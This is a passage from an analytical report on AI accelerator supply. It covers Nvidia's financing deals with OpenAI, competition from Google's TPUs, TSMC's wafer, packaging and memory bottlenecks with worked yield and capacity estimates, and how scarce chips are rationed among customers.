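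Nvidia also sells to a wide range of buyers. Hyperscalers accounted for $60 billion of its data-centre revenue in the October quarter. The other $47 billion, or 44%, came from neoclouds, industrial companies and other businesses, few of which design their own accelerators. Even Google buys Nvidia's GPUs to rent out, so a developer whose software depends on CUDA can change cloud providers without changing chips. Google's chief executive, by contrast, has said the company will deliver TPUs for use outside its cloud to a "select group of customers".

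Nvidia secures parts early through supply agreements that run to the end of the decade. Its commitments had reached $390 billion by October, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026).

### The OpenAI deals

Nvidia's support for OpenAI has changed several times, and the companies never signed contracts for the largest reported amounts. In September 2025, Nvidia (2025) announced a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages, as OpenAI installed at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. In December, Fortune (2025) reported that the two companies had still not finalized an agreement. The plan shrank to a $30 billion equity stake in early 2026, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026).

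| Date | Nvidia's support | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Staged investment in OpenAI | Up to $100 billion | Letter of intent, later reduced |
| Early 2026 | Equity stake in OpenAI | $30 billion | Reported investment |
| July 2026 | Guarantee for the Ohio campus | About $250 billion | Reported talks, later reduced |
| July 2026 | Financing for the chips at the campus | $350 billion | Reported talks |
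| August 2026 | Guarantee for the first phase in Ohio | Up to $105 billion | Signed |
| August 2026 | Shares in the campus developer, SB Energy | $1.5 billion | Announced |

Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt*, describes both of the July proposals.

SB Energy, a company backed by the Japanese investor SoftBank, will build and own the campus and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. Nvidia supports the first 4.25 gigawatts and has an option on another 3.75 (Nvidia, 2026). The first 800 megawatts should open in 2028.

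The guarantee takes effect if OpenAI misses its lease payments, or becomes insolvent and defaults. SB Energy must then try to find another tenant at the same price and, if that fails, try to sell the site (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*). Nvidia pays only the difference between a guaranteed minimum value and what SB Energy recovers. If the minimum for one building were $10 billion and a new lease were worth $7 billion, Nvidia would pay $3 billion. The contract limits Nvidia's total payments to $105 billion. News reports disagreed about whether the guarantee covers the rent or the buildings. Both descriptions are partly right, because unpaid rent triggers the guarantee and the site's lost value determines how much Nvidia pays.

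OpenAI has promised to repay anything that Nvidia pays out. State of AI points out that Nvidia would need this promise only after OpenAI had failed to pay its rent. The promise therefore reduces Nvidia's risk very little, though a bankrupt company may still repay some of its debts. Nvidia's guarantee makes up for OpenAI's lack of a satisfactory credit rating, and it ends early if OpenAI earns one.

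The guarantee has the same weakness as Broadcom's promise about Anthropic's leased TPUs, because Nvidia would most likely have to pay when demand for AI was low. Few other companies would then want 4.25 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in rural Ohio. But a building with a power supply keeps its value much longer than the chips Broadcom's promise covers.

In return, Nvidia will be the exclusive supplier for the first phase, with limited exceptions, so OpenAI will have to put most of its own chips, and any TPUs it buys, somewhere else. According to State of AI, Huang puts OpenAI's existing and planned commitments at about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee* (Rooprai and Bautzer, 2026) reports that Nvidia could earn $600 billion from OpenAI by 2030 if the total reaches 16 gigawatts.

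That is $37.5 billion per gigawatt. Nvidia puts the full cost of a gigawatt at $50–60 billion (Hong, 2026, *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower*), so it would receive 63–75% of that. But the $600 billion is an estimate and includes an option that Nvidia has not yet used. OpenAI would also have to pay for much of the equipment from revenue it hasn't earned yet.

The guarantee looks like a good bet for Nvidia if OpenAI survives long enough to fill the campus with one generation of equipment. At a 72.5% margin, those sales would earn Nvidia $109–145 billion in gross profit, more than the maximum it could owe. If OpenAI failed before buying the equipment, Nvidia would lose the sales and might still have to pay.

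The risk is also far larger than any Nvidia had previously taken on for customers' buildings. Its first guarantee, disclosed in late 2025, was capped at $860 million, and a few months later its guarantees totalled $3.5 billion. By November 2026 the total was $118 billion, with Ohio accounting for 89%.

### Did the threat of TPUs save OpenAI 30%?

Patel and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that OpenAI had saved about 30% on its whole fleet of Nvidia GPUs without installing any TPUs. They argue that Nvidia offers large AI labs equity investments because an open price cut would lower its margin and alarm investors. The 30% figure counts Nvidia's investment as if it were a discount on GPUs.

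The size of the original plan fits this reading. The plan's $100 billion for 10 gigawatts works out to $10 billion per gigawatt, or 27% of the $37.5 billion that Nvidia now expects to earn from each gigawatt.

But a company doesn't get a discount on chips just by selling shares to its supplier. Suppose a company worth $900 billion sells its chip supplier $100 billion of new shares. The company is now worth $1,000 billion, including the cash, and its earlier owners hold 90% of it. Their stake is still worth $900 billion, so the chips are no cheaper for them. They would gain only if the supplier overpaid for the shares, or if the company could not have raised the money on equally good terms elsewhere. OpenAI may well have gained in the second way, because it needed enormous sums, but that benefit is hard to express as a percentage of the price of a GPU.

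OpenAI also hadn't received the $100 billion. A few days after Patel and colleagues published their estimate, Nvidia confirmed that the deal was still only a letter of intent. Spread over OpenAI's 12 planned gigawatts, the later $30 billion stake comes to $2.5 billion per gigawatt. Even if all of that counted as a discount, it would be only about 7%.

The evidence that TPUs caused the offer is also weak. The timing fits, since reports that OpenAI was renting TPUs appeared three months before the letter of intent. But OpenAI was working on its own chip, which gave Nvidia another reason to make the offer. Nvidia has invested in neoclouds that had no plans to use TPUs, so it funds customers for other reasons too. Better evidence would be an offer that Nvidia improved after OpenAI received a bid from Google, but no such offer is public.

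### Is Nvidia paying for its own sales?

Critics also accuse Nvidia of circular financing, in which a supplier's investment comes back to it as revenue. Hong reports that Nvidia's shares fell about 4.5% during trading in July when news of the possible $250 billion guarantee came out.

Huang rejected the charge when Nvidia announced the Ohio deal, answering, "No. OpenAI will pay the lease." He argued that AI labs have customers and revenue but are growing too fast to borrow enough on their own credit. He added that if OpenAI left the campus, other companies could use it, because so much software runs on Nvidia's chips. State of AI replies that the dispute is about whether anyone would finance the campus without Nvidia's promise, since nobody doubted who would pay the rent.

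Nvidia's direct investments are too small to explain most of its sales. Its $30 billion stake in OpenAI equals about 14% of its $212 billion revenue in the July and October quarters. Most hyperscalers can pay for their GPUs with money from their other businesses.

Nvidia depends on AI labs more indirectly, through hyperscalers that buy many GPUs because the labs have promised to rent them. On the November call, Nvidia put the cloud industry's backlog of signed orders at $2.5 trillion. Anthropic's minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft would make up about 11% of that if the backlog includes all of those payments. Critics who accuse Nvidia of circular financing are therefore mostly wrong about where its revenue comes from today, but right that a few labs' difficulties could spread to many of its customers.

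Nvidia is trying to move more of the lending to other companies. In August 2026 it announced plans with six financial firms, including BlackRock and Goldman Sachs, to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure. A Bank of America analyst saw this as a step away from financing by Nvidia, while traders at Wells Fargo expected Nvidia to stay involved. The Ohio guarantee, signed a week later, supports the traders' view. Nvidia has since said it will mostly limit its own financing to land, power and buildings.

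### Why neoclouds stay with GPUs

Google tried to get the neoclouds CoreWeave and Crusoe to host its TPUs, but The Information reports that the talks largely failed. Executives at CoreWeave, Lambda and Nebius later said they had no plans to adopt TPUs soon.

Marc Boroditsky of Nebius, which rents out GPUs, said that 99% of the demand his company sees is for Nvidia's GPUs, and that the few customers who ask about TPUs are often former Google employees. The figure probably understates the demand for TPUs, since customers who want them have little reason to call Nebius. But it does describe the market in which Nebius has to find customers.

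Wide demand for GPUs matters to neoclouds because they sign long leases. Patel and colleagues put the useful life of a GPU cluster at four to five years and a typical data-centre lease at 15 years or more. If a customer leaves, a neocloud with GPUs can seek a replacement among almost all AI developers, while one with TPUs has far fewer candidates. The largest of these, Anthropic and Meta, can deal with Google directly. When Fluidstack took on TPUs, Google removed much of this risk by guaranteeing part of its rent.

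Nvidia also has influence over these companies as their main supplier, an important investor and in some cases a customer. Patel and colleagues write that neoclouds with Nvidia as an investor treat TPUs, AMD's GPUs and even another company's network switches as off limits. They expect more neoclouds to have to choose between hosting TPUs and getting early supplies of Rubin.

Nvidia says it allocates chips according to whether a customer's site and funding are ready. No public evidence shows that it has punished a neocloud for considering TPUs, but a neocloud that depends on Nvidia may avoid them without being threatened. Customer demand for Nvidia's GPUs alone could also explain the neoclouds' choice, even if Nvidia applies no pressure. Boroditsky himself expects customers to use a wider mix of chips in the long run.

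### Competition inquiries

Competition authorities have looked into whether Nvidia uses its position unfairly. French officials searched its local offices in 2023. Bloomberg reported in September 2024 that the US Department of Justice had sent Nvidia a subpoena over concerns that the company made it harder to switch suppliers and penalised buyers who also used other chips. Nvidia denied receiving a subpoena.

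China's case went further. In December 2024 its market regulator began investigating Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, the networking company behind much of Nvidia's rack and data-centre equipment. In September 2025 it announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken Chinese competition law. Two months later the White House said China had agreed to end such investigations of American chip companies. None of these inquiries had led to a public penalty by the end of 2025.

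### A new chief executive and a lower margin

Nvidia defends its position through software, networking and advance orders for supply. Developers have built AI software on CUDA, its programming platform, since 2007, and code written directly for CUDA must be changed to run on Google's TPUs. Nvidia also sells the equipment that connects its GPUs, a business it expanded by buying Mellanox in 2020 for about $7 billion, so customers can buy a complete system from one company. It also commits to buying components and manufacturing capacity in advance, which helps it secure chips when supply is limited.

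The October quarter ended before Huang left, so its results don't measure how Nvidia performs without him. The forecasts are more informative. *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Kress predicted revenue of $130 billion for the next quarter and raised the growth forecast for fiscal 2028, the year to January 2028, from 70% to 75%. Products planned through 2028 and long supply contracts make a sudden change unlikely.

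Nvidia's future decisions are the greater uncertainty. Kerravala argues that Nvidia has shown it can carry out its plans without its founder, but hasn't shown who will choose its direction. A more cautious successor might refuse to give another guarantee like the one in Ohio, which would make it harder for Nvidia to keep customers who can't borrow on their own. Kress would not necessarily be more cautious, since she signed the filing that disclosed the guarantee.

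Nvidia also expects its gross margin to fall to 71–72% in the quarter to January 2027 and to recover only to 72–73% in fiscal 2028. Shilov reports that rising costs led it to revise its pricing strategy for that year. A lower margin doesn't have to mean lower prices. If a product costs $25 to make and sells for $100, each of these changes would reduce the margin from 75% to 72.5%:

| Change | New cost | New price |
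|---|---|---|
| Nvidia cuts the price by 9% | $25.00 | $90.90 |
| Costs rise by 10% and the price stays the same | $27.50 | $100.00 |
| Costs rise by 14% and Nvidia adds only the extra cost to the price | $28.40 | $103.40 |

Only the first would be a price cut that competition from TPUs might explain. Higher costs are the more likely cause, since PYMNTS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Rejects ‘AI Bubble’ After Record Q3 Results* reports that Kress had already warned of them in November 2025. But on the latest call, Nvidia did not rule out adjusting its prices in response to competition.

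Higher costs for memory and other parts affect TPUs too, but a supplier with a high margin has to raise its price more to preserve that margin. If a part becomes $1,000 more expensive, a supplier has to raise its price by $4,000 to keep a 75% margin, but by only $2,000 to keep a 50% margin. By accepting a lower margin, Nvidia can keep rising costs from widening the price gap between its GPUs and Google's TPUs.

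## Why can foundries not make more AI chips quickly?

A new leading-edge chip factory takes two to three years to build and another one or two to reach full output. Decisions made in 2023 or earlier therefore largely determined how many AI chips TSMC could make in 2026. A typical accelerator also needs advanced packaging and HBM, which are both in short supply. TSMC is now building nearly 20 factories, but it expands more cautiously than many customers would like because it would bear much of the loss if demand fell.

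### Making a leading-edge wafer

A chip factory, or fab, builds many copies of a chip, called dies, at once on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon usually 300 mm across. Machines cover the wafer with a film, coat it with a light-sensitive chemical, project a pattern onto it and etch away the unwanted material. The fab repeats this for dozens of layers, which takes more than a thousand steps for the most advanced chips. A wafer typically takes three months or more to finish, so even a fab with spare capacity can't fill a large order in a few weeks.

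The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of EUV machines. Today's machines can expose at most 26 × 33 mm (858 mm²) at a time. Engineers call this the reticle limit, after the mask that holds the pattern. Designers of large accelerators often make dies close to this limit and join several in one package.

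Besides TSMC, only Samsung and Intel make chips on comparable processes in large volumes. Press reports in June 2026 put TSMC's output on its 3-nanometre node, N3, at up to 175,000 wafers a month. N3 brought in 33% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter, more than any other node, according to Wallstreetcn's Chinese transcript of TSMC's October 2026 earnings call.

TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a node once it reaches its target, and puts new money into the next node. It has made an exception for N3:

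| New N3 fab | Status in October 2026 | Start of volume production |
|---|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | On schedule | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second fab | Building finished, tools going in | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, additional fab | Newly announced | First half of 2028 |
| Japan, second fab | On schedule | 2028 |

Production starts on these dates, but full output comes later. In TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei said that ramping up production takes one to two years after construction. He said in July that developing an entirely new process, building the capacity and ramping it up now takes five to seven years.

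TSMC can get some extra N3 wafers sooner by converting tools from its 5-nanometre lines. But Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs use a 4-nanometre process from the 5-nanometre family, so conversion can reduce the supply of one accelerator to increase that of another. TSMC also plans to close two old fabs and use the space for leading-edge work. It expects yearly capacity for N2, its newer 2-nanometre node, to more than double in 2027.

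Clean rooms and tools limit how quickly foundries can expand. A fab needs a clean room, a hall with carefully filtered air, before it can install any tools. The tools are also scarce because, according to Wei, equipment makers can't get enough components from their own suppliers (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). An analyst on the July call noted that ASML had just announced an expansion of EUV capacity for 2028, which is too late to help much with the present shortage.

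TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, said in July that he foresaw no bottlenecks to its expansion plans, a month after Wei had described the shortage of tools. Both statements can be true if the plans already reflect the tools TSMC expects to get. In that case, Huang's assurance covers only the planned expansion, and TSMC might still find it hard to build more.

A shortage of skilled workers can also delay new fabs. In 2023 TSMC postponed production at its first Arizona fab to 2025, citing a shortage of people who could install the equipment. It started volume production there in late 2024. TSMC begins each new node in Taiwan because the fab has to work closely with the company's research teams. This makes it harder to spread the newest production around the world.

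### How many chips come from one wafer

Consider a die of 800 mm², close to the reticle limit. For a wafer of diameter *d* and a die of area *S*, engineers estimate the number of whole dies as

$$N\approx\frac{\pi(d/2)^2}{S}-\frac{\pi d}{\sqrt{2S}}=\frac{70{,}686}{800}-\frac{942}{40}=88.4-23.6\approx 64$$

The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's. The second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge.

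Not all 64 will work. A speck of dust or a flaw in a layer can ruin a circuit, and a large die is more likely to contain one. The share of dies that work is the yield. The simplest model assumes that defects fall on the wafer independently of one another. With *D* defects per square centimetre, the share of dies without any defect is

$$Y=e^{-SD}$$

Foundries rarely publish *D*, so assume 0.1. An 800 mm² die covers 8 cm² and has 0.8 defects on average:

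| Defects on the die | Share of dies | Dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9% | 28.8 |
| One | 35.9% | 23.0 |
| Two | 14.4% | 9.2 |
| Three or more | 4.7% | 3.0 |

Fewer than half of the dies are perfect. (Real defects tend to cluster, which leaves more dies untouched than this model predicts.)

Chip companies can still sell many defective dies because an accelerator consists largely of repeated units, and the manufacturer can switch off faulty ones. Nvidia's H100, for example, has 144 streaming multiprocessors on its 814 mm² die, but the main data-centre version uses only 132. A die with a few broken processors therefore meets the same specification as a perfect one. Companies may also sell weaker dies as cheaper models.

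Suppose that 80% of the example die consists of such units, with enough spares, and that a defect anywhere in the other 20% ruins it. Only 1.6 cm² is then vulnerable, and the usable share rises to

$$e^{-1.6\times 0.1}=85.2\%$$

This gives about 54 usable dies per wafer instead of 29.

Yield also explains part of the delay after a fab opens. At 0.3 defects per square centimetre, a plausible rate for a young process, the same wafer would have about six perfect dies and 39 usable ones. Engineers can then raise output considerably by reducing defects, without adding machines.

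### Packaging

The processor and its memory need thousands of connections between them, too many for the coarse wiring of an ordinary circuit board. TSMC connects them with a method called CoWoS, short for "chip on wafer on substrate". It makes a wafer of densely wired base layers, places processor dies and HBM stacks on each base layer, joins them and fills the gaps. It then cuts the wafer into separate modules and mounts each one on a substrate, a small board that connects it to the rest of the system.

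Manufacturers test the parts before assembling them. If a package contained two processor dies and eight HBM stacks, each with a 2% chance of being faulty, only 82% of packages would have ten good parts (0.98 to the power of 10). This testing has also become a constraint. Wei said in July that testers are in short supply and that some customers' products need more of them than expected.

Only about one in 50 of TSMC's CoWoS packages now fails in assembly, judging by the title of Chen (2026), *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands*. Each failure can waste two good processors and eight memory stacks, so using a less experienced packager with a lower yield would be expensive.

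The main problem is capacity. An accelerator with two 800 mm² dies and eight HBM stacks might need a base layer of about 53 × 53 mm, and a CoWoS wafer holds about 16 of these. In this example, one N3 wafer supplies dies for 27 accelerators, so TSMC needs more CoWoS wafers than N3 wafers.

Packages are also growing. By October 2026 TSMC was mass-producing packages five times the reticle limit and developing versions nine and 14 times the limit. The largest would cover about 12,000 mm², and only two or three would fit on a round wafer. Each package would hold more processors, but much of the wafer would be wasted. TSMC is therefore developing CoPoS, which uses rectangular panels. Wei said in July that the pilot line needed about another year to mature.

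TSMC doesn't publish its CoWoS capacity, and outside estimates vary, though they agree that it is growing very fast. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) gives 130,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026 and 260,000 by 2028. The Taiwanese news site TechNews reports that the bank Mizuho raised its 2026 estimate from 120,000 to 140,000. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) cites market talk of at least 200,000 for 2027.

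Packaging lines are quicker to equip than leading-edge fabs. Chen puts the wait for tools at seven to nine months or more, but TSMC also needs a building to house them. TSMC may be causing some of the delay itself, since equipment makers were still waiting in July for it to decide how to divide its orders.

TSMC was spending 10–20% of its 2026 capital budget, or roughly $6–13 billion, on packaging, testing, mask-making and other items. Wei still told analysts in TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that packaging was so tight that "it limits my customers' growth". In September, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) found all three in short supply. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* describes one possible response, but a higher price would not increase supply in the short term.

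### High-bandwidth memory

An HBM stack uses the same memory cells as ordinary DRAM, the type of memory chip that computers use for their working data. To make a stack, the manufacturer etches tiny vertical channels through DRAM dies, fills the channels with metal and grinds the wafers very thin. It then stacks eight, 12 or more dies on a base die that controls them. The metal channels carry data up and down the stack.

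Small losses compound when dies are stacked. If each layer has a 99% chance of bonding correctly, 88.6% of 12-layer stacks and 85.1% of 16-layer stacks will have no bonding failures. A failure in the last layer can waste all the good dies below it.

HBM also uses more factory capacity than ordinary memory. Micron said in 2024 that HBM3E, then the newest version, needed about three times as many wafers as standard DDR5 memory to make the same number of gigabytes. The vertical channels take up space on each die, and more of the output is lost during production. When a memory maker switches a line to HBM, it gives up about three gigabytes of ordinary memory for each gigabyte of HBM, which leaves less for computer and phone makers. Wei expected PC companies to respond to the shortage by putting less memory in their machines.

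SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron can convert existing lines, but a large increase in total output requires new fabs, which take about as long to build as TSMC's. Micron broke ground in Idaho in September 2022, and in December 2025 it expected the first wafers from there in mid-2027.

A memory maker can supply HBM for a particular accelerator only after the customer approves the part. Reuters reported in May 2024 that Samsung's HBM had failed Nvidia's tests because of heat and power consumption. Samsung disputed this, but the first press reports that its most advanced HBM3E had passed came in late 2025. Samsung was the world's largest memory maker for most of that time.

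Memory makers also have reasons to be careful about expanding. All three lost money on memory in 2023 because they had expanded before demand for computers and phones fell. The shortage has since made them very profitable. In July Wei joked that he was jealous of a memory company's 86% gross margin, compared with TSMC's 67.7%. Such profits can pay for new fabs, but memory makers could lose much of them in another glut. High prices for ordinary memory also weaken the incentive to convert lines to HBM.

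The memory and processor shortages are partly connected. TSMC lists HBM base dies among the products it makes on N3, so some of the newest memory competes with accelerators for the same wafers.

### What a one-gigawatt data centre needs

If Huang's estimate of 1.5 million GPUs for OpenAI's Ohio campus refers to the first 4.25 gigawatts, one gigawatt powers about 350,000 GPUs. Each would need almost 2.9 kilowatts, including its share of the power used by the CPUs, network and cooling.

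The table shows what it would take to make 350,000 accelerators. Each has two of the 800 mm² dies from the earlier example and eight HBM stacks with 12 memory dies each.

| What the data centre needs | Assumption | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Finished accelerators | 2.86 kW each, everything included | 350,000 |
| Packages started | 98% work after assembly | 357,000 |
| Usable processor dies | Two per package | 714,000 |
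| Leading-edge wafers | 54 usable dies per wafer | 13,200 |
| CoWoS wafers | 16 packages per wafer | 22,300 |
| HBM stacks | Eight per package | 2.9 million |
| DRAM wafers | 528 dies of 120 mm² per wafer, 90% of them good, 99% success for each bonded layer | 81,000 |

One gigawatt of AI chips would take about 8% of a month's reported N3 output and 17% of the monthly CoWoS capacity expected at the end of 2026. It would need six times as many memory wafers as processor wafers, though a DRAM wafer is much cheaper to make.

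The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the chip company could sell only perfect dies, it would need 24,800 leading-edge wafers instead of 13,200. If the accelerators used packages five times the reticle limit, only 10 to 12 would fit on a CoWoS wafer, and the data centre would need at least 30,000 such wafers.

These figures are also minimums, because the table leaves out CPUs, network chips and HBM base dies, some of which use the same advanced processes and packaging. TSMC could not devote all of N3 to accelerators, since it also uses that process for phone processors and many other chips. OpenAI's roughly 12 gigawatts of existing and planned Nvidia systems would alone take two months of TSMC's entire CoWoS capacity at the end-2026 level, and other AI companies want several gigawatts each.

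### Why TSMC is careful

TSMC has to pay for a fab years before it knows how many chips it will sell. Suppose a fab costs $20 billion, which the company spreads over five years as an expense of $4 billion a year. Staff, power and maintenance cost another $1.5 billion a year regardless of output, and materials cost 15% of revenue. At full output, the fab sells $12 billion of wafers a year. (These are invented figures, but the pattern is typical.)

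| Capacity in use | Revenue | Costs | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $12.0 billion | $7.3 billion | $4.7 billion |
| 80% | $9.6 billion | $6.9 billion | $2.7 billion |
| 54% | $6.5 billion | $6.5 billion | None |
| 40% | $4.8 billion | $6.2 billion | Loss of $1.4 billion |

A 20% fall in sales reduces profit by more than 40%. Closing the fab wouldn't recover the $20 billion spent on it, so its owner would usually keep it running and cut prices, which would also reduce profits at the owner's other fabs.

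Asked in TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) whether AI demand was real, Wei said he was "very nervous" and that careless investment would be "a big disaster". He had spent months asking cloud companies about their finances and what they gained from AI.

TSMC also plans for less demand than its customers forecast. If three AI companies each expect to win half of a market and order chips accordingly, their forecasts add up to 150% of the market, even if each is sincere. Wei told analysts that he believes every customer, but "you put all the truth together, it's not a truth". TSMC has sent its own teams to check the construction progress and power supply of American data centres, so that its chips don't end up in storage.

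TSMC's spending has nevertheless risen quickly. It invested $101 billion from 2023 to 2025. In January 2026 it planned to spend $52–56 billion that year, and by July it had raised this to $60–64 billion. Wei gave stronger demand as the main reason and more expensive tools as the second, so not all of the increase pays for extra capacity.

In October TSMC raised its forecast for 2026 revenue growth to 44% but left its capital budget unchanged, as Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports. It spent $40.6 billion in the first three quarters, so to reach even the bottom of its budget range, $60 billion, it would have to spend $19.4 billion in the fourth, 41% more than in the third. TSMC gave no budget for 2027, but analysts expected it to spend about $75 billion on average, and UBS expected $90 billion.

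Some customers and analysts think TSMC should have moved sooner. Wei said cloud companies told him that TSMC's chips were the bottleneck and that he should solve that before worrying about their electricity. On the July call, Sunny Lin of UBS called it "essential" for TSMC to show more determination to expand. Gokul Hariharan of JPMorgan suggested that a long shortage was bad for TSMC too, because it gives competitors an opening.

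The critics' best evidence is that TSMC cut its capital spending from about $36 billion in 2022 to about $30 billion in both 2023 and 2024, just as ChatGPT set off the AI boom. An additional fab started in 2023 could have been producing chips in 2026. The cut looked reasonable at the time because TSMC's revenue fell in 2023 as people bought fewer phones and computers, but such cuts can restrict supply years later, when demand is much stronger.

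Nvidia's and TSMC's incentives also differ. Huang's Ohio estimate implies equipment revenue of $100,000 to $133,000 per GPU, so the 26 finished accelerators from one wafer would bring Nvidia between $2.6 million and $3.5 million. Press estimates put the price of an N3 wafer at around $20,000, though TSMC also earns revenue from packaging. Nvidia therefore loses far more revenue than TSMC when a wafer isn't made, but TSMC loses more when a fab sits idle. Customers could narrow this difference by paying for capacity in advance or promising to buy its output even if demand falls.

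TSMC can also afford some mistakes. At the end of September 2026 it held $126 billion in cash and securities, about two years of capital spending at the current rate, and its gross margin was 66.4%. Only a deep and lasting fall in demand, not one disappointing year, would cause Wei's "disaster."

Still, extra spending by TSMC in late 2026 would add little supply before 2028 or 2029. It also wouldn't fix the memory shortage, since TSMC doesn't make DRAM. TSMC's caution is a good explanation for part of the wafer and packaging shortage, but it can't explain the whole shortage of finished accelerators.

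### What other manufacturers have delivered

Packaging is the easiest step to move elsewhere, because another company can package dies that TSMC has made. Intel's method, EMIB, places small silicon bridges in the substrate where two chips meet, instead of putting a large base layer under the whole package. This avoids much of the waste from cutting large base layers out of round wafers. A newer version, EMIB-T, adds vertical connections through the bridges to help supply power.

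Intel has used EMIB in its own products for years, so the basic method works, but it has a much shorter record with very large accelerators for other companies. Wei said in July that the technology looked good "according to the newspaper", and none of the analysts who asked him about it cited any volume Intel had delivered. Liu (2026), in *TSMC welcomes EMIB relief as MediaTek pressure eases*, reports that TSMC welcomes such competition. It has good reason to, since every die Intel packages may come from a wafer that TSMC would otherwise have sold later or not at all.

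Outside packagers already do part of the work. Taiwan's ASE group, for example, mounts finished modules on substrates, the last stage of CoWoS. UMC, a foundry that specialises in older processes, can make base layers because their wiring is much coarser than a processor's. These companies can relieve TSMC at particular steps sooner than they can replace the whole process. According to the title of Wang (2026), *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*, they were adding capacity in July 2026. (OSAT is the industry's term for outside packaging and testing companies.)

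Amkor, an American chip-packaging company, agreed with TSMC in 2024 to provide advanced packaging in Arizona. It broke ground on a new campus there in October 2025 and expected production to begin in early 2028. TSMC's first packaging plant in Arizona was still waiting for permits in January 2026. Until one of these sites opens, many of the advanced dies made in Arizona will have to go to Asia for packaging.

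Replacing TSMC's wafers is much harder. Each foundry has its own design rules, so a customer has to redesign the chip, make test versions and wait for the new foundry to raise its yield. Wei estimates that the whole process takes about five years. He has an interest in discouraging customers from leaving, but TSMC's own experience with new fabs supports an estimate of several years.

Samsung began making 3-nanometre chips in June 2022, months before TSMC started volume production on N3, but this did not win it orders for Nvidia's main data-centre GPUs or Google's TPUs. Its best-known recent success is a $16.5 billion contract with Tesla, which runs from July 2025 until 2033. The contract shows that Samsung can attract a large AI customer, but it is mostly for future production. Groq also chose Samsung in 2023 to make its next inference chips. These chips also avoid the HBM shortage because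 they use on-chip memory.

Intel started volume production on its most advanced process, 18A, in late 2025, mainly for its own laptop processors. This is evidence that Intel can make advanced chips, but not that it can make large accelerators for other companies at a competitive yield. Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said in June 2026 that the company would continue to have TSMC make some of its advanced chips, according to the Taipei Times. If Intel moved that work to its own fabs, it would free capacity at TSMC even without winning any outside customers.

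SpaceX's planned Terafab may add to TSMC's capacity instead of competing with it. Wei said in October that the two sides were discussing whether TSMC could use the project's capacity, provided that TSMC operated the factory. They had not reached an agreement.

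## Who gets the scarce chips, and who is held back?

Most of the scarce chips go to companies that can commit to buying large quantities years ahead. Nvidia's purchase commitments to suppliers are the largest known, at $390 billion by October 2026, and the biggest cloud companies and AI developers make similar commitments further down the supply chain. Start-ups and universities compete for the remaining chips at rising rental prices, and Chinese developers get very few of the accelerators that TSMC makes. Shortages of power and buildings also delay some projects, and in 2025 they may have held back Google's TPUs more than any shortage of chips did.

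### How suppliers ration capacity

A foundry with too many orders could raise its price until enough customers gave up. TSMC mostly rations its capacity instead. Customers send it forecasts for several years ahead, it cuts the ones it doubts, and firm orders follow. Suppose a factory can make 100 wafers, and customers A, B and C order 70, 40 and 20:

| Rule | A gets | B gets | C gets |
|---|---|---|---|
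| Everyone gets the same share of their order | 54 | 31 | 15 |
| The same rule, but C pretends to need 40 | 47 | 27 | 27 |
| A has a long contract and comes first, B and C share the rest | 70 | 20 | 10 |

Proportional rationing rewards C for exaggerating its order, which is one reason TSMC checks whether its customers' data centres exist. A long contract discourages exaggeration because the customer has to pay for wafers it turns out not to need. But such contracts also mean that the whole shortage falls on the smaller customers. In the last row, B and C get half of what they ordered.

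A deposit makes a customer's promise to buy more believable, though a rich customer doesn't need to pay much in advance. *Nvidia 10-Q for period ended October 26, 2025*, a wiki summary of a securities filing, lists $50.3 billion of supply commitments and only $3.5 billion of prepayments, equal to 7% of the commitments. A start-up with no profits would probably have to put down a far larger share. A record of accurate forecasts should also help. So should experience with TSMC's earlier nodes, because engineers who know the design rules are less likely to be late with a new chip.

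Large companies can also survive a wrong guess that would put most chip start-ups out of business. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge in early 2025, mainly for chips and parts it had ordered for China before the US government required an export licence.

### Who holds the capacity

TSMC doesn't publish its customers' shares, so the available figures are estimates by analysts and supply-chain contacts. Chen, citing such contacts, reported in September 2026 that Nvidia and Apple still dominated TSMC's advanced manufacturing and packaging. Amazon had recently sent TSMC more AI chip designs, so its chip unit, Annapurna, was getting more 3-nanometre capacity. Apple's phone processors use leading-edge wafers but no HBM, so an accelerator company that got Apple's wafers would still need to find memory and packaging.

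For packaging, the best-known breakdown comes from the bank Morgan Stanley, which in July 2025 forecast how many CoWoS wafers each company would use in 2026:

| Company | CoWoS wafers in 2026 | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 595,000 | about 60% |
| Broadcom, for Google, Meta and OpenAI | 150,000 | 15% |
| AMD | 105,000 | 11% |
| All others, including Amazon's design partners | about 150,000 | 15% |

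Google was to get about 90,000 of Broadcom's wafers. That figure is probably too low now, because Patel and colleagues saw large upward revisions to TPU orders the following month, and Anthropic's order for up to a million TPUs became public only in October 2025.

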